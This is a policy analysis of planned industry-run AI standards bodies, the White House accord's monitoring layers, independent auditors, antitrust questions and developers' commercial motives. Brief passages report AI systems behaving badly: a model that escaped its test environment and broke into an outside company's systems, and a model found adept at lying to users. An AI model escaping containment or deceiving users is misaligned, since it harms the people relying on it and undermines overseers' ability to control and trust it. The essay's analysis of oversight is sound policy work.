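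## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body that would set standards for testing the most powerful AI models before release. Some of its work would overlap with CAISI's, but no government would supervise it. The idea began as a proposal for a body much closer to a public regulator.

### From an essay to a working group

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It called on the United States to create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Hassabis wanted most of its funding to come from industry, because the body would need a lot of computing power and highly skilled staff.

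The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether outsiders could download it. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Executive Order 14409. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

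Hassabis had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Kahn explains in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the new body too. But Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the federal version stalled.

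The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were also talking among themselves before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and for companies to coordinate on testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push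 against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he intends to spend more time on policy.

As of early December 2026, the authority is still a plan. The three companies behind it have not announced a launch, although an online report says it launched in October. According to press reports, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certifying auditors would take it well beyond the Frontier Model Forum, an existing nonprofit. The forum's *Our mission* describes it as overseen by a board of its member companies.

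### What the plan takes from FINRA

FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms and punishes those that break the rules. If a broker sells a cautious pensioner a very risky fund, FINRA can fine the firm and suspend the broker or bar them from the industry. It can also expel the firm, which is a severe penalty because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA also needs the SEC's approval for significant changes to its rules, and the public can comment on them first.

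The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the authority as the press has described it.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of rules | The SEC, after public comment | The body writes the tests and works with federal agencies on national security | No government approval |
| Board | More public members than industry ones | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source representatives | Not announced |
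| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market | Voluntary, since no law requires it |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Public regulator above it | The SEC | The US government; the SEC in the White House version | None |

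The September plan keeps FINRA's private, industry-run form but leaves out the law that makes firms join and the regulator that can overrule FINRA. The companies could agree by contract to accept fines, but they could also leave. Only a government can bar a developer from the market. Even if a government gave the authority that power, a public body would probably need to oversee it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

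An agency other than the SEC could supervise the authority, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has a similar relationship with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory standards for the power grid. Their arrangement may be a better model for AI, because the standards are technical and the commission can order the corporation to write one on a subject it has neglected.

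FINRA has many critics despite its powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly. According to SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. It chose its own criteria for that judgement, but they do not affect the count of zero.

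An AI body would also face problems FINRA does not have. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A company could also withdraw that access if it disliked a result. They recommend long-term agreements that tie a company's funding of the body to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. They are less confident than Hassabis that an independent board majority is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

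### The White House accord

Five days after the report that the companies would go ahead alone, President Trump signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and creates no new law, as Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Engineers monitor a model during training and use, watching especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure it does not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

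If another model escaped its test environment and broke into an outside company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, the internal team would have to find out why the monitoring had failed, and the outside auditor could test the team's explanation. But the reports would go to the developer's own board. Basu (2026) described one of the administration's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

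The accord originally set no dates. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They promised to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will only "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by that date. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors' work itself has no deadline.

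The order of these deadlines is awkward because auditors need criteria to audit against, but the companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord prescribes no common testing method, so six favourable reports might not mean the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline by using evaluators they have already given access.

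The dates are still an improvement on an open-ended promise, because from 1 January journalists and investors can ask each company who its auditor is. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, which are not part of the three-company working group and whose leaders have argued against coordinated intervention or new regulation. The six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This work could overlap with that of the planned authority, and it is not clear how the two would fit together.

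### Independent verification organisations

Several American legislatures have considered letting private organisations test AI systems while a public body decides which organisations are qualified. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) reviews these laws and bills. The crucial difference is that under the companies' plan, the authority would certify auditors on behalf of the industry whose members they then examine.

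| Law or proposal | Status | Who approves the evaluators | Whether developers must use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations | No; a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No agency named | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
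| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Audits of frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | The largest frontier developers, twice a year |

California's law sets up a way to approve evaluators, but nobody has to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies. It names no agency to approve those auditors, however, so a developer might be the first to decide whether its auditor qualifies. The federal proposals would provide for approval and also require developers to hire approved auditors, but they would give a large new job to CAISI, which is short of money and leadership, or to its parent department.

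A law can give companies a reason to take part in voluntary evaluation. In Connecticut, a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This resembles Europe's presumption of conformity but has less legal force.

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates a conflict of interest, even if a public agency has approved that evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund in advance, based on how much work their systems require. One public or independent body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would choose among them for each job and pay them from the fund.

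A developer that wanted to release a medical chatbot, for example, would pay its fee but would not choose who tested the chatbot. Qualified evaluators would submit plans explaining what they would test and what information they needed. The administrator would reject evaluators that lacked the right expertise or security before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest, but not because it expected a harsh report. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it found, and could not also sell the developer advice on fixing the problems.

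Under the proposal, if the developer refused to provide records, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

Some American companies already have to pay for oversight bodies they don't choose. Public companies pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and the SEC approves the board's budget. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products. These fees can still give companies influence, since the drug regulator negotiates performance goals with the industry each time Congress renews them. Voluntary funding gives an oversight body even less independence. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against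 Meta's moderation decisions, but the board depends on the company for further money.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a compulsory market for it. Their paper also shows that much would have to be set up first, including the fund, its administrator and accepted qualifications for evaluators. The companies' authority could probably start sooner. That would matter if dangerous models arrive within the next year or two, though less so if the authority could not stop a release.

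The two designs also differ in scope. Most of the laws and proposals above deal mainly with frontier models, and the federal ones concentrate on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine ordinary uses as well, because the same model can be harmless when it drafts emails but need independent testing when it screens job applicants. The planned authority is poorly suited to this work because its founders know far more about their models than about the workplaces that use them.

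### Rules that members can already meet

If the authority required only tests that its founders' current models already passed, its certificate would reassure customers without making anything safer. The tests could hurt a smaller rival that had to pay for them and delay a release. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them.

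Hassabis anticipated some of this in the July proposal. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier thresholds, and any organisation could qualify as a frontier developer. The body would update its tests, perhaps every three months at first, and would eventually write its own and keep them hidden from the companies. These are good protections, but the three companies have not publicly committed the new authority to them. Hassabis also wanted developers to advise on the first set of tests, which would probably influence what people later regarded as normal.

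Nguyen and colleagues suggest a firmer separation, in which no industry money would fund writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead pay for testing equipment and software that every evaluator could use, and institutions with a public-interest record would run the tests. Developers would still contribute engineers and computing power, where their help is hardest to replace, but would have less control over what counts as a pass.

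Rival developers could also test one another's models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to do this for their commercially available models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But each company would know that the other would be testing its models too, which might encourage both to be lenient. The agreement also would not cover unreleased models.

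### Whether the authority would displace public law

An industry body can make laws seem unnecessary even when it has no legal power to replace them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, saw merit in Hassabis's idea partly because he preferred it to direct government regulation. Legislators who agree with him may be less willing to pass a compulsory scheme once the authority exists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear plan for making the rules mandatory.

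The companies can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight first and that the White House failed to agree on it. Hassabis wanted his voluntary tests to become compulsory, and Amodei and Altman have made their own federal proposals. A working private body could also give legislators tested procedures to adopt, much as company safety frameworks did for California. But the companies would then have written the first draft of the law, and the authority has no announced date or condition for handing over to a public regulator.

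Congress can override state laws, which an authority set up by three companies could not do. The Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws and create federally licensed evaluators, who could be sued only for wilful misconduct. Small evaluators may need some protection, because one large claim could bankrupt them, but the act would also protect evaluators who were careless. Replacing state laws with federal audits might be worthwhile if the audits were strict, but not if they repeated what the companies already did voluntarily and the state rules they replaced were stronger.

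### Collusion and the antitrust question

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to test models is usually easy to defend, because it lets customers compare products while the companies keep competing. An agreement on when to release models is much riskier, because customers can't switch to a rival that has also promised to wait. Hassabis's proposal included both kinds of agreement, since his standards body could run tests and coordinate a slowdown.

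Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Altman disagreed with Amodei, saying that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

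Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case is about the slowdown rather than the standards authority. Executives can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of a private commitment. They might look for it in the companies' talks about a standards body, even if those talks were only about testing.

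Ferguson's concern has some basis in the history of standards. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote their way, and they won by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from antitrust law. The steel companies had to recruit voters because the association had many other members, but three founders of an AI authority might not need extra votes to get their way.

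A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies can face in antitrust cases. It covers only bodies with open procedures and a balance of interests, and it does not protect the companies that take part. An authority that gave Cohere, customers and independent experts real votes would therefore have a stronger legal position and a better answer to the accusation that it is a cartel.

A waiver might protect useful cooperation, but competitors could also use it to protect agreements that had little to do with safety. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The FTC could, for example, say that it does not object to competitors sharing reports of a model that escaped its test environment, but that they should not discuss prices or release dates. Such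 guidance would give companies some confidence, though it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers.

### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry is a test case for standards set by an industry body without firm penalties. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

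King and Lenox studied what kinds of company joined Responsible Care and whether members improved faster than non-members. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business.

Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. The industry cut its emissions, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up the improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies chose whether to join, so the study can't completely rule out other differences between the two groups. The programme may also have improved things that emissions figures don't measure, such as emergency planning. Still, these results cast doubt on the hope that shared codes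 and pressure from fellow members would be enough.

A simple calculation shows why a company might join and then do little. Let *B* be the value of membership to the company, *C* the cost of following the rules, and *p* the chance that the body expels a member that ignores them. A member that complies gains *B* − *C*. One that doesn't comply gains (1 − *p*)*B* on average. Compliance is therefore the better financial choice only if

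*p* × *B* > *C*.

If membership is worth $10 million to a company and compliance costs $4 million, the chance of expulsion for breaking the rules has to exceed 40% before compliance makes financial sense. If the body never expels anyone, the company does best by joining and ignoring the rules. Membership is worth far more when a company needs it to stay in business, as most brokers need FINRA membership. If it were worth $1 billion, a chance of expulsion above 0.4% would be enough. A fine works the same way, with its amount in place of the value of membership, so a $1 million fine could never make a $4 million rule worth following, even if every offender paid it.

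The study therefore suggests that an AI authority needs explicit penalties that outweigh what a developer saves by breaking the rules, and someone outside the industry to check compliance. Expulsion from a voluntary body may not be enough, because customers could keep buying from the expelled company. The authority would also be reluctant to expel a company that funds it. If three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost the authority a third of its income. The power to block a release would be much stronger, but it would have to come from law.

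King and Lenox could detect the programme's failure only because a federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions every year. AI developers publish no equivalent figures. Unless developers are required to publish them, outsiders may be unable to tell whether companies that join the authority become any safer than those that stay out.

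## How a company's market position shapes what it asks for

A safety test costs a company money even if its model passes, because someone has to run the test, write the report and deal with the auditors. Much of this cost is fixed, meaning it hardly depends on how many customers the company has. A large company can spread it over more revenue, so economic theory predicts that market leaders will object less to rules requiring such tests and may even ask for them.

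### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, argues that a leading firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, so the leader can raise its prices or take some of their customers. In the paper's model, the leader gains if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its average cost. Unlike a firm that sells below cost to ruin a competitor, the leader doesn't have to lose money first or drive anyone out of business.

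Suppose a testing law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, like the framework duty in California's SB 53, and costs each of them $20 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $2 billion | $20 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 0.2% |

If every company's profit before this cost is 10% of revenue, the cost equals 2% of the largest company's profit and 40% of the profit of the company just over the threshold. That company made $50 million a year just below the threshold and must reach $700 million in revenue to make that much again. The threshold protects start-ups but gives a growing mid-sized company a reason to stay small or sell to a larger one. Legislators could reduce this jump in cost by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

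The leader doesn't gain automatically. If it keeps 40 cents of each additional dollar of sales, it needs $50 million in new sales, a tenth of the smaller company's revenue, to recover its own $20 million cost. If three leaders each pay the cost and split the lost customers equally, the smaller company has to lose 30% of its sales before any of them comes out ahead. A flat yearly cost also gives the smaller company no direct reason to raise its prices, because the cost is the same however much it sells. Customers would leave only for an indirect reason, such as the company cutting its research and its models getting worse.

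Delay is a different kind of cost because being large doesn't make it easier to bear. Suppose a new model would add 10% to a company's yearly revenue. Waiting a month would cost a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue about $83 million and one with $500 million about $4 million, which is about 0.8% of revenue for each. Delay hurts most when a company depends on frequent releases or when its rivals don't have to wait, so a very rich company may accept an audit but still oppose a 30-day review.

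The kind of threshold also determines which companies are covered. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts a developer with $100 million in revenue, however capable its model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposes a threshold based on computing power, and Hassabis's proposal for a standards body uses benchmark scores. Either could cover that developer, which would spend a fifth of its revenue on the $20 million tests. There is a good safety argument for covering it, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. But unless someone helps to pay for the tests, few small companies will be able to build frontier models.

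### Rules that assume control after release

Open-weight developers couldn't fully meet some proposed requirements, however much money they spent. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release, but Mistral could switch off only the version it hosts, not the copies that people have downloaded. Hassabis wants developers to help deal with serious weaknesses discovered after release. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected model, but it can't make anyone install it. Testers also have reason to apply stricter standards before a release that can't be reversed.

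*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, treats restrictions on open models as a central part of Amodei's programme. It compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. The worry about competition is fair, but a generic drug contains an ingredient that regulators have already approved, while a new open-weight model may have abilities that nobody has tested. Amodei's proposed measures don't single out open models, but they would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights (the trained parameters), which a company that publishes them can't do.

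American policy may favour open developers instead. In August 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors To* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government's voluntary testing framework would exempt American open-weight models. Officials had discussed drafts with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The final framework is confidential, so outsiders can't confirm that it includes the exemption. If it does, a company could avoid a review by releasing its model with open weights, the form of release that is hardest to withdraw.

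### What the companies have asked for

The table compares positions companies took in 2025 and 2026, based mostly on executives' statements and the agreements their companies signed. The Huawei entry is an inference from the posts its employees hold on standards committees. Those posts suggest that Huawei values international standards, but they don't show what it wants the standards to contain.

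| Company or group | Market position | Position on standards and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed frontier developer | Mandatory tests, with a government able to block a release; a slower pace at the frontier |
| OpenAI | Mainly closed frontier developer | A US-led international forum; common standards; a slower pace |
| Google | Frontier developer that also sells chips and cloud computing | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight; did not sign the Paris Call |
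| Microsoft | Cloud supplier and model developer | Backed Google DeepMind's proposal; signed the Paris Call |
| Meta | Social media company with closed and open-weight models | Each company responsible for its own safety; opposed delays and shared standards |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier to much of the industry | Safety as an engineering task for companies; opposed new regulation |
| xAI | Frontier developer, part of SpaceX | Backed a slower pace; proposed that rivals test one another's models |
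| Mistral | Open-weight developer | Signed the Paris Call, which promises common evaluation standards |
| Huawei | Chinese maker of chips and models | Active in ISO and IEC committees |
| America's AI Deployer Council | Large businesses that use AI | More influence on policy; concerned about missing incident information and sudden shutdowns |

Some companies that support testing would probably never have to submit a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of the payments company Block and the file-storage company Box endorsed Hassabis's plan, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman.

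### Three chief executives, three referees

By mid-July 2026 the heads of the three leading developers had each published a plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* stresses how much the plans had in common. All three called for outside tests before release, American leadership, and rules limited to the most powerful models. They disagreed about who should be able to stop a release.

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants them regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes. A qualified third party would test each model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of human control, and for automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model on those grounds alone, with protections against political favouritism. Either an agency or private organisations could do the testing if the government authorised and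 inspected them, although Axios describes the proposal as a federal agency with blocking power from the first day. Amodei is therefore closer to Hassabis on testing than the comparison with aviation suggests.

Under Hassabis's plan, failing a test would stop a release only once the industry-funded body's reviews had become compulsory. He also gives developers a reason to take part that doesn't depend on hurting rivals. Official "Frontier Lab" status would carry "significant prestige", and Google would be among the first to hold it.

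Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), governments, independent experts and others would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine a uranium enrichment plant and would see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre. OpenAI's domestic proposal from June was also mild on enforcement because its evaluator couldn't block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted.

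The fixed-cost argument helps to explain why three rich companies all accept testing, but not why they want different bodies to oversee it. Commercial motives don't explain the difference well either. A forum that rewards compliance with access to models suits OpenAI, whose models other countries want, and an industry-funded body suits Google, which can afford the fees, but these explanations would work just as well if Altman and Hassabis had swapped proposals.

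The foreign policy Amodei proposes would raise some rivals' costs more directly. He wants tighter American export controls on chips and a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to adversaries. His stated reason is that autocracies could use powerful AI for war and repression, but Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competition. A Chinese developer therefore has good reason to prefer ISO and IEC, where China's delegation has a vote, over a body led from Washington.

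### Meta and Nvidia

Delay seems to explain Meta's position on testing better than fees do, since Meta can afford any test that Google can. The fixed-cost argument implies that Meta should be fairly relaxed about testing, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word manifesto in August 2026 against giving any one government or company too much control over AI. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as more worried about centralisation than about the specific risks that others discuss. He also wrote that a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, and a month is the maximum length of the reviews that Hassabis and the White House had in mind.

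Meta announced in the manifesto that it would resume releasing open-weight models, starting with Muse Glimmer. That gives it another reason to resist rules that assume developers can control a model after release, but it was already resisting in 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. In May 2026, before the open releases resumed, Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to shelve an early version of its order on model testing, which OpenAI supported. Musk and Meta denied this. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, both said the conversations with Trump took place only after he had decided not to sign.

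Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary review would one day become mandatory. Anyone who expects that will judge a voluntary scheme by the burdens it could impose later, and Hassabis's plan openly provides for a shift from voluntary to mandatory.

Zuckerberg objects to industry regulators as well as government officials. In September he reportedly called Trump about another proposed regulator, although both versions under consideration were industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Meta would prefer that no public or private body govern the industry and that each company answer for its own products (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*).

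Nvidia sells chips to many of the competing developers, so it gains little from a rule that helps one customer at another's expense. A slowdown in AI development could reduce what all of them spend, and export controls shrink its market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. Fladgate reports that he also dismissed warnings about human extinction as unscientific, but said that laboratories that can't contain their experiments should shut down. Those laboratories may well be Nvidia's customers, so this last remark doesn't help Nvidia's sales.

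### Businesses that use the models

Companies that only use AI gain nothing from making it more expensive to develop, and they may pay for testing through higher prices. They also suffer when a model fails. Seven of them launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They complain that policymakers have mostly consulted the companies that build AI.

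In *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026), John Bailey, an adviser to the council, says that developers have to report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using the models. If a model has started ignoring instructions, an airline that uses it to schedule maintenance may be the last to find out. Bailey also worries about "kill switches", because shutting a model down abruptly can create new dangers for a company that has built it into critical systems. Anthropic's customers experienced an abrupt shutdown in June, when export controls led the company to take Fable 5 offline for everyone.

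JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, is building a second group that has approached more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water, transport and other sectors. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that members would share information about AI risks and work on them with the government. Dimon has said that access to advanced AI must be controlled, and compared Anthropic's Mythos to handing individuals ballistic missiles. So the deployers want more than looser rules. They want to know about failures early and keep their systems running while someone fixes the model, aims that will sometimes conflict with a quick shutdown. Smaller businesses need the same information, but all seven founders of the council are very large companies.

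### Musk, the accord and the Paris Call

Musk responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown with "Dario is right". If xAI trails the three leaders, a slowdown gives it time to catch up. This is the reverse of raising rivals' costs, because a limit on the leaders benefits the company behind them. But by the same reasoning, Meta should have supported the slowdown, and it didn't.

Musk also seems to distinguish between slowing down and having a regulator. His proposal that competitors test one another's models needs no government body. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang each called the White House shortly before a proposed federal oversight body disappeared from the agenda. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the proposed body's delay to public objections from Zuckerberg and Huang and doesn't mention Musk. Even if Duprey is right,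 Musk's two positions are consistent, because a developer can want its rivals to slow down without wanting an agency to supervise its own work.

Meta's position changed very little when it signed the White House accord on 29 September. It had resisted a shared body with standards for everyone but accepted company-level controls. In his August manifesto, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve its safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them. The accord likewise lets each company choose its auditor and sends the reports to that company's board. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) records that Zuckerberg praised this arrangement after the signing while still distancing Meta from the calls for a slowdown.

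The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security fits the prediction worst. Ten companies and six countries signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. BetaKit reports that they also agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early and shut systems down when something goes wrong.

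The small companies signed the declaration, but if large companies like common standards and small ones fear them, Google should have signed and most of the others should have stayed away. The small companies may have signed because the declaration commits them to very little. It sets no shared risk limits, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. Signing may also give them a say in the standards that follow. In September, Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, but in November Cohere signed alongside two of them. Perhaps Cohere objects less to common rules when governments help write them.

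Google's absence is harder to explain, because it was planning a standards authority with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. It may prefer a body based in the United States, as Hassabis proposed, or it may not have wanted to sign a declaration that the American government hadn't signed. The second explanation is weak because Microsoft also depends on good relations with Washington and did sign. The declaration remains open, so Google may still join.

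### Other motives, and how to tell them apart

Several other motives could produce the same requests. Amodei may believe what he writes about the danger, and Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, when it was much smaller. OpenAI has also held itself back without restricting any rival. Fladgate reports that it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after tests showed that the model was adept at lying to users. But customers don't want a model that lies to them, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason.

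A company would show its sincerity more clearly by holding back a model its customers wanted while a rival sold one just as risky. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. That argument is equally consistent with sincerely wanting the law to bind everyone and with wanting it to burden competitors.

Amending a testing law so that public money pays for small developers' tests could separate these two motives. The law would be just as strict but would no longer raise those developers' costs much. A company worried about dangerous models should still support it, while one that mainly wanted to burden competitors should lose interest. 李 reports that the planned standards authority's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, which hints that the aim is not to burden rivals. Their models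 could still come under the authority's standards later if they reached its thresholds, and some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry.

Fear of state laws is another possible motive. Axios notes that all three chief executives prefer American national leadership to a patchwork of state rules. California's governor added to the pressure on 18 September by ordering a review of the state's AI safety laws and work on a "kill switch" for rogue models. If this fear drives a company, its support for a federal law should depend on whether the law overrides state rules or, if the company mainly worries about liability, whether it protects the company from lawsuits. Anthropic's record is some evidence against this explanation. Amodei says the company supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although his co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's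 bill before legislators weakened it. Semafor reported that OpenAI was also pushing for state regulation in May 2026, with the White House's consent.

Plans to sell shares to the public could also affect what a company asks for. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that carried 李's report, described an Anthropic listing as imminent in September. Investors like predictable rules and dislike scandals, but they also pay for growth, which a slowdown would reduce. If a planned listing influences a company's requests, those requests should change soon after the sale.

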